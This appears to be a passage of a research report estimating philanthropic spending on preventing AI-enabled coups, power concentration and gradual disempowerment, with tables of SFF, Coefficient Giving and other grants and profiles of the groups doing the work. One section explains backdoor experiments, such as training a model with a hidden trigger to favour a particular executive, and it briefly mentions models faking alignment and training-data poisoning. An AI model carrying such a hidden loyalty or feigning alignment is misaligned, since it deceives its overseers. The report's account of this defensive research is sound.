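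The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the results of the first round with the new panels, and the fund published the same breakdown for 2025.

| Who directed the money | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track recommenders | $11.78 million | 62% | $14.97 million | 44% |
| Freedom recommenders | $3.29 million | 17% | $13.99 million | 41% |
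| Fairness recommenders | $2.26 million | 12% | $1.80 million | 5% |
| Simulated average recommender | $1.69 million | 9% | $3.58 million | 10% |
| Total | $19.01 million | | $34.33 million | |

For 2024, SFF planned $1 million to $3 million for each of its two special panels, and both came close to that. For 2025, it estimated $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom panel directed three and a half times the maximum estimate, while the fairness panel directed less than the minimum.

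The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it expects. In the first half of 2023 it gave $21 million against an estimate of $10 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. So it isn't surprising that the whole 2025 round exceeded its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. More unusually, the freedom panel accounted for $10.7 million of the round's $15.3 million growth, or 70%.

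Tallinn sets the budgets, so the jump was probably mostly his doing. He may have become more worried about tyranny. He may also have come to like this panel's judgement on AI safety in general, and might have trusted its members just as much had they sat on the Main Track. The published amounts fit either explanation.

These figures also leave out a separate 2024 round in which SFF expected to give $4.1 million for work on building guarantees into computer hardware. Including that round would lower the freedom panel's share for 2024 from 17% to 14%.

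### What applicants said they were targeting

SFF also broke down its 2025 funding by the tracks that applicants chose to flag. Applicants who flagged neither track received $18.91 million (55%), those who flagged both received $10.71 million (31%), those who flagged only fairness received $3.6 million (10%), and those who flagged only freedom received $1.11 million (3%).

Freedom therefore accounts for 41% of the money in the first breakdown and 3% in the second. Fairness accounts for 5% in the first and 10% in the second, where its share is larger than freedom's. SFF warned that recommenders had crossed track boundaries "substantially" and that this made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

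The example of Ana and Ben shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose Ana sits on the freedom panel and Ben on the Main Track. The laboratory flagged its application for freedom, and the institute flagged nothing. Ana directed $150,000 of the $250,000, so freedom's share is 60% when counted by recommender. The laboratory received $100,000, so the share is 40% when counted by application. Yet Ana gave nothing to the laboratory, which had flagged freedom, and the 40% excludes the institute, which studies coups.

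Overall, the freedom panel directed at least $2.17 million, about 16% of its money, to applicants who had not flagged freedom. It directed $13.99 million in total, but applications that flagged freedom, alone or together with fairness, received only $11.82 million from all recommenders combined. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because this minimum assumes that no other recommender funded any application that flagged freedom, which is very unlikely.

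The mismatch is greater for fairness. Applications that flagged fairness received $14.31 million, but the fairness panel directed only $1.8 million. At least $12.51 million (87%) of these applicants' funding therefore came from people outside the panel.

Applicants' choices are weak evidence too. Each track an applicant flags invites three more recommenders to look closely at the application, so flagging both adds six. An organisation that tests AI models could reasonably say its work serves both freedom and fairness, and it has little reason not to. That may be why applicants who flagged both tracks received more than twice as much as those who flagged only one. The 3% for freedom alone excludes applicants who were concerned about tyranny but also flagged fairness.

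### Where the freedom panel's money went

The ten largest sums the freedom panel directed in 2025 made up half of its total. The table lists the six largest, with Forethought for comparison.

| Recipient | From the freedom panel | Total award | Part that was a matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,561,000 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
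| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $749,000 | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) | $689,000 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $584,000 | $1,635,000 | None |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $538,000 | $572,000 | $300,000 |
| Forethought | $6,000 | $103,000 | None |

ACS is the research group of Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the only one of the six clearly connected to the arguments about power. MIRI works mainly on misalignment, PIBBSS supports AI safety researchers, and the other three work on AI policy broadly. Further down the list, the panel gave $213,000 to the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns against ageing and death. Forethought, which published the main report on AI-enabled coups, got less from the freedom panel than the $17,000 it got from the fairness panel or the $66,000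 it got from the Main Track.

MIRI's award may partly reflect the makeup of the panels. The Main Track directed only $46,000 to MIRI in 2025. Two of that track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. If they recused themselves from decisions about it, MIRI had fewer possible supporters on that panel, and a larger share of its money would have had to come from elsewhere. Alternatively, the freedom panel may have funded MIRI first, and the remaining Main Track recommenders may then have thought it had enough.

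### Matching pledges

Much of this money depended on other donors. In 2025, for the first time, applicants could take some or all of their funding as a matching pledge. Each applicant chose its matching rate and its deadline for raising the outside money. ACS chose a rate of 1.5, so Tallinn would add $1.50 for every outside dollar, and it had to raise $204,000 by the end of 2025 to claim the full $306,000. The Effective Institutions Project chose 0.25 and needed $1.43 million from others to claim $358,000.

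Pledges made up 91% of the money awarded to the freedom panel's two largest recipients. The rest was early grants of $20,000 to PIBBSS and $215,000 to MIRI. All the pledge deadlines had passed by the end of September 2026, but SFF published its list before then, so the list doesn't show how much the recipients claimed.

Pledges also affected who received money. SFF's algorithm raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted pledges, to credit the outside money they would bring in. This makes sense if other donors give more because of the match. If a donor would have given $100,000 to MIRI anyway, the pledge brought in no new money and the higher evaluation was a mistake. Organisations with many other supporters probably find pledges easiest to accept, and researchers in a new and politically sensitive field may have few supporters.

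### Forethought and the Alignment of Complex Systems group

Forethought received $103,000, or 0.3% of the round, but that share may understate how interested SFF's recommenders were in coups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the recommenders' ratings to simulate how a larger round would have been distributed. With another $5 million, Forethought would have received $80,000 more, or 1.6% of the addition, and MIRI would have received $30,000. With another $15 million, Forethought would have received $170,000 more.

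So the recommenders thought Forethought's next dollar was worth nearly as much as the last dollars they gave, and they would rather have given a small additional sum to Forethought than to MIRI. The S-Process should produce that preference, because MIRI already had $1.6 million by then. Forethought may also have asked for little or had other donors, either of which would lower its award without the recommenders thinking less of its research. The simulation weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it, because $170,000 out of $15 million is still not much for the organisation most closely identified with the subject.

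ACS looks like a much better example of money following an argument. It received $64,000 in 2024 and $706,000 in 2025, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out between the two awards. The freedom panel's part rose about 57-fold, from $12,000 to $689,000, while the panel's total grew about fourfold. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on the panel in both years, along with an anonymous third member each year, so a change of evaluators is a less likely explanation than usual. Even without the matching pledge, ACS received $400,000 in 2025, more than six times what it got the year before.

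But the same panel increased its funding for MIRI about 29-fold, from $54,000 to $1,561,000, though MIRI had no new research programme on disempowerment that would explain the increase. PIBBSS was not among the 2024 recipients but got over $1 million from the panel in 2025. Large increases were evidently common that year for organisations the freedom recommenders liked. ACS may also have asked for more money in 2025, or needed it more.

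The award was also general support, not a grant for work on disempowerment. The paper probably raised the panel's opinion of the group, since it was prominent and close to the track's theme. That would make the award partly a reward for the paper. It doesn't show that the panel wanted $706,000 of further work on gradual disempowerment, or that ACS did that much.

The strict count for SFF is zero in both years because none of its awards is listed as funding a project specifically about power concentration or disempowerment. A broad count that includes only ACS and Forethought comes to $64,000 in 2024, or 0.3% of the round, and $809,000 in 2025, or 2.4%. Including more organisations would raise these figures, but it can be hard to decide which ones to include. For instance, SFF's Main Track recommenders directed $522,000 to Longview in 2024, but few people would have counted that grant before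 Longview issued its call on extreme power concentration two years later.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's count, used a similar method to estimate AI's share of the round, which is a much easier question. Its minimum included only money for organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI, and its maximum included money for all those that did some AI work. These came to $28.2 million and $30.6 million, close enough that their average, about 86% of the round, is a good estimate. For power concentration, the minimum would be close to nothing and the maximum would depend on how many general AI policy groups had ever written about it, so an average would mean very little.

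### The theme or the people?

If Tallinn had put the three freedom recommenders on the Main Track in 2025 and let them direct the same sums, they could have made the same awards, because they would have had the same applications and the same right to fund any of them. The freedom panel's share would then have been zero instead of 41%, with no difference to any recipient. This is the main reason to think the 41% mostly reflects how much Tallinn trusted these recommenders.

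Mowshowitz's own writing supports this. As a recommender in 2021 he had struggled to find good applicants. In 2024 he found "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications and nearly every organisation trying to grow (Mowshowitz, 2024, *The Big Nonprofits Post*). A year later he found even more strong organisations, many of which were outgrowing what the recommenders could support (Mowshowitz, 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). He wrote both posts to help readers, whatever cause they cared about, find organisations he thought were doing good work. He seems to have been looking for the best organisations by his own standards, not only those that would protect freedom. His account also suggests that the sums were larger in 2025 partly because there was more to fund. But he was one of three recommenders, and SFF doesn't publish what each one directed.

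The fairness panel is better evidence that a theme can change who gets funded. In 2024 about 93% of its money went to applicants that got nothing from the nine Main Track and freedom recommenders. Several were university laboratories, such as the AI Governance Lab at Brown University, which received $326,000. By choosing recommenders with a different outlook, SFF funded organisations that it would probably have missed, even though the rules didn't require the panel to fund them.

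In 2024, about 55% of the freedom panel's money went to applicants that neither of the other panels funded. One was the Charter Cities Institute, which received $119,000. It promotes new cities with their own rules, which closely fits SFF's goal of preserving self-governing territories. In 2025, the share going to applicants that no other panel funded fell to 14% for the freedom panel and 28% for the fairness panel.

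This comparison is flawed because a recommender may give nothing to an applicant only because someone else paid first, and because it counts even a token $7,000 from the Main Track as overlap. But the fall is so large that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it. As the freedom panel directed more money, it increasingly backed organisations that the rest of SFF's recommenders also thought worth funding.

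The theme's influence is hard to separate completely from the panelists' personal taste, because SFF chose them partly for their belief in freedom. For example, someone who distrusts concentrated authority may be more willing to fund a new policy group than a large established one. The theme probably affected the choice of panelists much more than it affected the panel's decisions.

### The 2026 round

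SFF kept both tracks for 2026 and repeated its reasons for them in *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, which it updated that March. It again estimated $2 million to $4 million for each, and $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track. If all three panels stayed within these ranges, the freedom panel would direct between 8% and 25% of their combined total. However, the freedom panel had the same estimate in 2025 and spent $13.99 million.

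Applications closed on April 22, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September. It appears not to have published them by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether the freedom panel's share in 2025 was the start of a trend or just an unusual year.

SFF also added three separate rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", and planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on each. The last round is relevant to gradual disempowerment, although SFF didn't use the term. SFF argued that technologies for enhancing people, particularly their intelligence, could help humans keep pace with AI in the economy. If humans kept pace, firms and governments would still need them, and they would keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

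Human enhancement is a very different remedy from tracking human influence or limiting what AI does. It would need to work, reach most people and keep up with software that improves every few months. If only the rich could afford it at first, it might give a few people an even larger advantage over everyone else, which the fairness track exists to prevent.

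## Coefficient Giving's grants and the share of all AI safety money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totaled about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Any estimate of how much donors spend on preventing coups or gradual disempowerment therefore depends mostly on Coefficient. A search in early December 2026 found no Coefficient grant made for either purpose, but it covered only some of Coefficient's grants. Coefficient also influences money that is not recorded in its grant database.

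### How much Coefficient spends on AI

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It reached this pace partly by simplifying approval, so that a typical grant now needs one person's agreement besides the investigator's. Its giving to all causes passed $1 billion in 2025, according to its annual letter, so about a third went to this AI work.

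These figures are commitments, some covering several years, which may explain why the totals for 2026 don't seem to fit together. Smith reported that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web reported that roughly half would go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. If the other half went to AI, nothing would remain for farm animals or for biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million. The $2 billion and the AI figure could both be right if the first counts mainly what Coefficient pays in 2026 and the second includes money promised for later years.

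Coefficient Giving doesn't break down its AI grant total by risk, but it names some of its largest grants of 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. This was its largest AI safety grant ever, and 40 times the maximum FLI offered for all its projects on power concentration. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. These three grants make up about 30% of the year's expected $1 billion, and Coefficient describes none of them as work on power concentration.

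An older Open Philanthropy list of 25 recent AI grants, as of 2025, gives some idea of the smaller grants. The 24 with published amounts total $27.9 million. Judging by their titles and recipients, about 50% of the money went to policy and governance groups, 30% to measuring AI's abilities and effects, and 20% to technical research and training. The titles include export controls on AI chips, bootcamps, benchmarks and general support for think tanks. None mentions coups, concentrated power or disempowerment.

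### The $40 million call on misalignment

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and the main deadline was April 15.

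The call was about AI systems that might "pursue goals that no one gave them". This wording leaves out secretly loyal systems, which pursue a goal that somebody gave them. Staff listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked eight as favourites, including testing whether people could contain a model working against them and studying models that only pretend to be aligned during training. None of the 21 areas was about who should control an AI system that works as intended.

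Research on backdoors, one of the topics Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund, would still help against coups. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model to see whether standard safety methods can find or remove them. One team might train a model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then give it to a second team that doesn't know the phrase. If the hidden behaviour is to favour a particular chief executive, the experiment tests for secret loyalties. Some of the $40 million may therefore have paid for protection against a coup by an AI company, though this research would have done little to stop a president from seizing power by openly giving orders to obedient robots.

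A proposal to study how a coup might happen was harder to fit into the call. The closest area was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", but staff had marked it as one of three areas with a higher bar, and encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those three. Staff might also ask applicants to connect their proposals to the two scenarios behind the call, both about misalignment. Open Philanthropy's governance call, which was open at the same time, suited such a proposal better because it included strategic analysis.

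### The search for grants on power

The December 2026 search found no Coefficient programme or grant whose stated purpose was work on coups, power concentration, secret loyalties, law-following AI or gradual disempowerment. It covered Coefficient's announcements and calls, the 2025 list of 25 grants, and a few older entries, and included a check for any grants to Forethought and similar groups. The table lists the closest matches.

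| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought Foundation | Not given | £278,488 (about $349,000) | Academic research on global priorities |
| Legal Priorities Project | June 2023 | $170,000 | General support |
| Legal Priorities Project | August 2023 | $75,000 | Summer research fellowship in law and AI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support |

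The grant in Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* was for research on how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible, especially in the long run, which is a much wider subject than coups. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* and a second Longterm Wiki entry reproduce the donor's descriptions of the two grants to the Legal Priorities Project. The project later became the Institute for Law & AI, whose researchers published an article on law-following AI in 2025, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2025*. Coefficient made both grants about two years before the article, and law-following AI is only one of several subjects the institute works on.

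The search can't rule out a few grants dedicated to this subject. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, counts 226 public grants in 2025 from the two Coefficient funds that pay for most of this work. If five of the 226 had been for work on power, a random sample of 25 would have missed all five about 55% of the time. The 25 grants on Open Philanthropy's list also aren't a random sample. Two of the titles are dated February 2025, so staff probably approved many of these grants before the coup report came out. The list is some evidence that Coefficient had no large programme on the subject in early 2025, but weaker evidence that it made no such grants later.

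Coefficient can support work on power without making a grant, as it did by recommending Forethought to other donors. Forethought's leader wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Coefficient and Longview had evaluated and endorsed it, and were pitching it to donors they knew. A reader asked why Coefficient hadn't filled the funding gap with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The leader replied that Coefficient was still excited about recommending Forethought, but had recently confirmed that it was "not a good fit" for Good Ventures' preferences. The leader could not give Good Ventures' reasons.

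So the lack of a recent grant to Forethought doesn't show that Coefficient's staff had a low opinion of Forethought's research. In a funding application, Forethought said it had raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. If some of them gave on Coefficient's recommendation, Coefficient helped fund research on coups in a way its grant database doesn't record.

### New projects that might count

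Coefficient now relies less on applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient staff member and published around May 2026, explains that the organisation closed a call for applications, apparently the one on governance, to free up time for creating new organisations. Staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder and help to start the project. Examples in the piece include a credible scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of AI systems' written reasoning, ways to verify agreements, and more specialised auditors.

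*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives other examples, including information security and better model specifications, the documents in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. Work on specifications could do a good deal to prevent coups. Forethought's likely research topics for 2026 include how such documents should handle "power-seeking requests", according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). A Coefficient grant for "model specifications" might therefore pay for a rule that stops AI from helping with a coup, and the strict count would leave that grant out.

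Founders can also apply through a public call. In the introduction to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, staff compare the institutions they want for AI with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, without naming a particular danger. Someone who wanted to audit military AI for secret loyalties could make a good case that they fit that description, but they would have to raise the subject themselves.

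### How the calls compare

| Call | Money on offer | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, technical AI safety, 2025 | Roughly $40 million, possibly much more | $50,000 to $5 million |
| FLI, power concentration, 2024 | Up to $4 million | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Longview, extreme power concentration, 2026 | No published total | $100,000 to $2 million a year |
| Coefficient, global health and wellbeing, 2026 | $10 million to $30 million | Not stated |

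Coefficient's $40 million call on misalignment was about ten times as large as FLI's $4 million call on power concentration. The real gap may be wider, since FLI's figure was a maximum and Coefficient was ready to exceed its own. But FLI's call was larger relative to its budget. The $4 million was nearly half of what FLI spent on grantmaking in 2024, while the $40 million was about 11% of Coefficient's AI commitments in 2025. That 11% leaves out the great deal of technical research Coefficient funds without calls.

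Longview Philanthropy's call is harder to compare because it has no published total. One grant in every area, each at the top of the typical range, would come to $24 million a year, while Open Philanthropy expected to spend $40 million in five months. Longview's total could be higher than its typical grant sizes suggest, because it told applicants that it had the resources for ambitious work and invited them to submit a second, larger version of a project with its own budget.

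The last call in the table shows that Coefficient is also willing to run large calls on AI's effects on society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says the call funds research, policy and other work to help AI improve human health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call is at least two and a half times the size of FLI's. A project on who benefits from AI might fit, but the call is about health and wellbeing and wouldn't count as work on power concentration.

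### The share in 2025

The total for 2025 starts with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. Adding $34 million from SFF and up to $4 million from FLI's programme makes $389 million. The other amounts come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose author says they are often best guesses:

- Longview, $60 million
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, $30 million
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, $10 million
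- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $10 million
- Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, $6 million
- the Long-Term Future Fund, $3 million

These add another $119 million, for a total of $508 million.

The strict count includes only FLI's 13 awards, which come to between $2.1 million and $4 million, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the total. The lower figure is the sum of the three awards whose amounts are public (to OpenMined, the Peace Research and Education Program, and Formation Research), and the upper figure is the programme's ceiling. The count would fall to about $1.1 million, or 0.2%, if it included only the three described projects that are clearly about extreme and lasting control. This assumes that two of them each got $500,000, the top of FLI's expected range. The third, Formation Research, received $80,300.

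Adding the $5.2 million that Forethought raised and the $706,000 that SFF awarded to Kulveit's research group brings the broad count to between $8 million and $9.9 million, or 1.6% to 2% of the $508 million total. SFF's $103,000 for Forethought is probably already part of the $5.2 million, so it shouldn't be added again. Forethought's 12 months may not match the calendar year, and the total may leave out money from some of Forethought's private donors, but neither problem changes the result much.

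The share could be five times larger depending on which organisations are counted. GovAI, for example, studies AI governance in general, so a reader could reasonably include or exclude it. Its general support grant made up 11% of the money on Open Philanthropy's 2025 list. If groups like GovAI received the same share of Coefficient's $351 million, they would add about $38 million, and the broad count would rise to between 9% and 10%. This extrapolates from a single grant, so it is only a rough guide to how high the broad count could go.

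A reasonable range for the 2025 share is 0.4% to 2%, counting only groups closely identified with the subject. The estimate depends much more on which groups are included than on errors in the total. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, based on the public grants of its two funds. That figure may include governance grants that Coefficient left out of its $351 million. Using the larger figure lowers the top of the strict count from 0.8% to 0.7%.

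Double counting also matters little. The bulletin warns that some money appears under two donors, for example when the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund. Even if all the money from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund were counted twice, removing the duplicates would lower the total by only $9 million. The overlap between Coefficient and Longview could be larger, since both advise rich donors and might each count the same gift.

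### 2024 and 2026

| Year | Total | Strict count | Broad count, closely identified groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $217 million | None found | $64,000 (0.03%) |
| 2025 | About $508 million | $2.1 million to $4 million (0.4% to 0.8%) | $8 million to $9.9 million (1.6% to 2%) |
| 2026, expected | About $1.8 billion | Perhaps $1.2 million to $24 million (0.1% to 1.3%) | Too early to estimate |

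The total for 2024 leaves out smaller donors and consists of $168 million from Coefficient, $19 million from SFF and at most about $30 million from Longview, which more than doubled its giving to over $60 million the next year. The broad count for 2024 includes only SFF's award to Kulveit's group. FLI opened its call in 2024 but published the awards in July 2025, so the table counts them in 2025. If FLI had already decided on all of them by the end of 2024, the strict count could be as high as 1.8% for 2024 and would be zero for 2025.

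The 2026 total relies on forecasts, again mostly from *AI safety funder bulletin*. They include $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. The bulletin calculated Longview's figure by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of its planned giving will go to AI safety. Without the foundation, the total would be about $1.5 billion.

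The strict count for 2026 assumes that Longview makes one typical grant in each of its 12 areas and that nobody else makes a dedicated grant. At the low end, the share would fall well below the 2025 level even though Longview had started a new programme. Total AI safety money may grow about three and a half times, so spending on preventing power grabs could easily rise while its share falls. With that growth, donors would need to spend $14 million on dedicated grants in 2026 to keep the share at 0.8%.

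### Money outside the records

Besides directing other donors' money, Coefficient gives advice that may lead to gifts it never records. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient would give free advice to anyone looking to donate significant amounts. By 2026, its staff were advising dozens of other AI safety donors, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If this advice led to $5 million in private gifts for research on coups in 2025, the top of the strict count would rise from 0.8% to about 1.8%. No public source shows whether such gifts were closer to zero or to $50 million.

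Unpublished grants create the same problem, probably on a smaller scale. *AI safety funder bulletin* could not establish the value of the unpublished AI grants. Even 1% of Coefficient's 2025 commitments would be $3.5 million, almost as much as FLI's whole programme.

An organisation may also be missing from the database because Coefficient has not yet reviewed it. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its author explained that groups Coefficient thinks well of can still be short of money, some because they want to rely less on Coefficient and others because they are waiting for its staff to look at their plans.

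Publication delays affect the 2026 figures most, since some of the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August may not have appeared in the database by early December. If Rosenfeld's team began looking for power concentration projects when he wrote his letter in April, and took a few months to find and approve them, the first grants would only now be appearing there.

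## The people and organisations that took up the work

According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people were working by late 2025 to stop AI from concentrating power. Most of them probably also had other work. They belonged to organisations that study several dangers from AI, and few of those organisations exist specifically to address this one.

| Group | When it took up the subject | Main work on it | Share of the group's work |
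|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2024, its first year | Report on AI-enabled coups | One of five research topics planned for 2026 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) | By early 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Uncertain |
| Formation Research | Probably by October 2024 | Planned forecasts and tests for lock-in | All of the project that FLI funded |
| Institute for Law & AI | By 2025 | Article on law-following AI | One of several subjects |
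| OpenAI's Strategic Futures team | August 2026 | A blog | Nearly all |

### Forethought

Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024, according to *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*. They built it out of the older Forethought Foundation and wanted it to stay small and to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. Its first research agenda included dictatorship and automated armies, but the founders did not set it up to prevent coups, and the agenda also covered new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital minds and the allocation of resources in space.

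In November 2026, Forethought's *About us* page listed 14 staff, nine of them researchers. None of their job titles mentions coups or power. Forethought planned five research topics for 2026: how AI systems should behave, coups, what a very good future would look like, deals with AI systems, and space. If the nine researchers split their time evenly across these topics, the equivalent of 1.8 researchers would work on coups. Forethought's contribution is therefore about two people if only work on coups counts, and 14 if all staff count. The true figure is probably above two, because the work on AI behaviour includes how a system should respond to someone seeking power.

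Davidson's own publications are similarly mixed. Forethought's page *Tom Davidson* lists ten articles since the coup report, none with "coup" in its title. Two are fairly close to the subject: one on whether a single country could outgrow the rest of the world, and one suggesting research on preventing training-data poisoning, which is one way to give a model a secret loyalty. Of the other eight, four are about how AI should behave, three about how fast AI and industry could grow, and one about moral public goods.

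A list of articles leaves out work done in private. For 2026, Forethought planned to help AI companies protect their systems from tampering and to encourage technical research on detecting secret loyalties. It also wanted to hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to do it. Any of this might succeed without leading to a publication, for example by changing a company's policy.

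Forethought also looked outside its staff for people to work on the problem. Through *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, a form that closed on February 1, 2026, it offered seed funding, paid contracts, introductions to funders, conversations with experts and help setting up projects. Applicants didn't need a concrete idea. Forethought particularly wanted people who knew about national security, information security, AI auditing, antitrust or the decline of democracies, and who were willing to think about AI running an army's command systems. 80,000 Hours sent its readers to a Forethought form and said Forethought would pass their details on to other researchers.

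Forethought did not state a budget on the form and warned that it might not reply to everyone. Donors' records would show any seed funding it gave only as support for Forethought, if at all. Forethought also mentors trainees through MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Forethought* page lists power concentration as one of six topics of interest, alongside distant subjects such as acausal trade (bargaining between agents that cannot communicate).

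### Older groups and a small new one

ACS was receiving money from SFF before it led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it is an older group that took up the subject. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, and not all of them work at ACS. David Duvenaud is a computer science professor in Toronto. Counting authors would overstate how many people ACS has working on disempowerment, and would miss anyone there who works on it but didn't sign the paper.

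A few months after the paper came out, Raymond Douglas, one of its authors, published a list of follow-up research projects and offered to help people who took them on. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests the subject was still at a very early stage, with plenty of easy questions that nobody had had time to answer. One of his suggestions was to develop AI that complements people instead of replacing them. A critic replied that this would at best slightly delay full automation, which would still arrive quickly.

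The Institute for Law & AI also added the subject to its existing work. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote its article on AI that follows the law, which 80,000 Hours calls the main paper on the topic. The article includes an agenda for further research that people outside the institute can take up.

Formation Research is the most specialised of the recipients, and it had probably chosen to focus on lock-in before either of the main papers came out. But the $80,300 it got from FLI is too little to do much with. Forethought's basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or roughly $317,000 each including events and overheads. At that rate, FLI's grant would pay for one person for three months.

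80,000 Hours also lists Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two older safety groups, among organisations that have worked on the problem or are interested in it. "Interested" could mean anything from a few conversations to a research team. Including all of Redwood's money from Coefficient would make the broad count several times larger, even though no more people would be working on coups.

Organisations can also change how they describe themselves faster than they change their work. A laboratory that studied backdoors in 2024 had good reason to describe the same research as work on secret loyalties in 2026, when Longview was inviting proposals on that topic. Some of the field's growth may be honest relabelling of this kind.

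### New teams in 2026

The clearest example of a new team is OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which Ball (2026) announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. He said the team was founded on the idea that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious category of risk. He combines the worries about coups and gradual disempowerment, since he thinks states may soon need neither human soldiers nor human taxpayers. He seeks a balance in which no company or small group can dominate the rest, but he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because that would let any malicious person do great harm.

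Davidson and his co-authors list the leaders of companies like OpenAI among the most likely plotters, so the team's work is most valuable if it can publish conclusions its employer dislikes. Ball wrote that the blog's posts give their authors' views, not OpenAI's, which is a modest sign that the team can do this. The team is small, and because the company pays for it, no estimate of donors' spending would include it.

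Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots advocacy group, in January 2026. One of its principles is that AI should help people and not replace them, which is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment. But its main goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, so it is at most a partial example. Longview's call invited people to start new organisations, but no awards have been announced, so it is too early to know whether anyone has started one.

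### Moves from Open Philanthropy

Davidson came to Forethought from Open Philanthropy, where he was a senior research analyst in October 2023, according to Journal of Democracy's *Tom Davidson*. He has also worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. Forethought counts him as a founder in mid-2024, but Berger wrote that he left Open Philanthropy in 2025, so he may have kept a post there while Forethought was getting started.

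Lukas Finnveden, his co-author, did not make the same move. When the coup report came out in April 2025, Finnveden's profile on an online forum listed him as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Forethought lists him as a research affiliate, not a member of staff. He later joined Redwood Research, according to Forethought's podcast episode *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*. He therefore moved from a donor to one of its largest grantees, but Redwood does not work mainly on power.

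One of the three people who wrote the main report on coups was therefore on the staff of the largest AI safety donor when it appeared. He stressed on his profile that his views were his own, and he may have written his part in his spare time. If he wrote it during working hours, Open Philanthropy paid for some research on coups that would not appear in its grant database. The sum would be a fraction of one salary, small compared with Coefficient's budget but not with an $80,300 grant.

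Coefficient's staff had worked with Davidson for years, which makes its endorsement of Forethought easier to understand. They could judge his research better than a stranger's, but they might also have been inclined to think well of it.

### 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years by that it mainly meant systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 it added "AI-enabled power grabs" near the top of its list, having previously listed stable totalitarianism as an emerging challenge (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It thought the new problem might deserve additional people even more than AI takeover, because so few were working on it, but might look less pressing once more people had studied it.

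Rose Hadshar of Forethought wrote 80,000 Hours' full profile, *Extreme power concentration*, which has the charity's highest priority rating. According to a recorded version, the profile was first published in April 2025 and updated that December. It describes three ways a small group could gain control. People could use AI to seize institutions, some could become so rich that institutions no longer constrain them, or most people could lose the ability to understand what is going on and organise against it. Hadshar worries most about combinations of the three.

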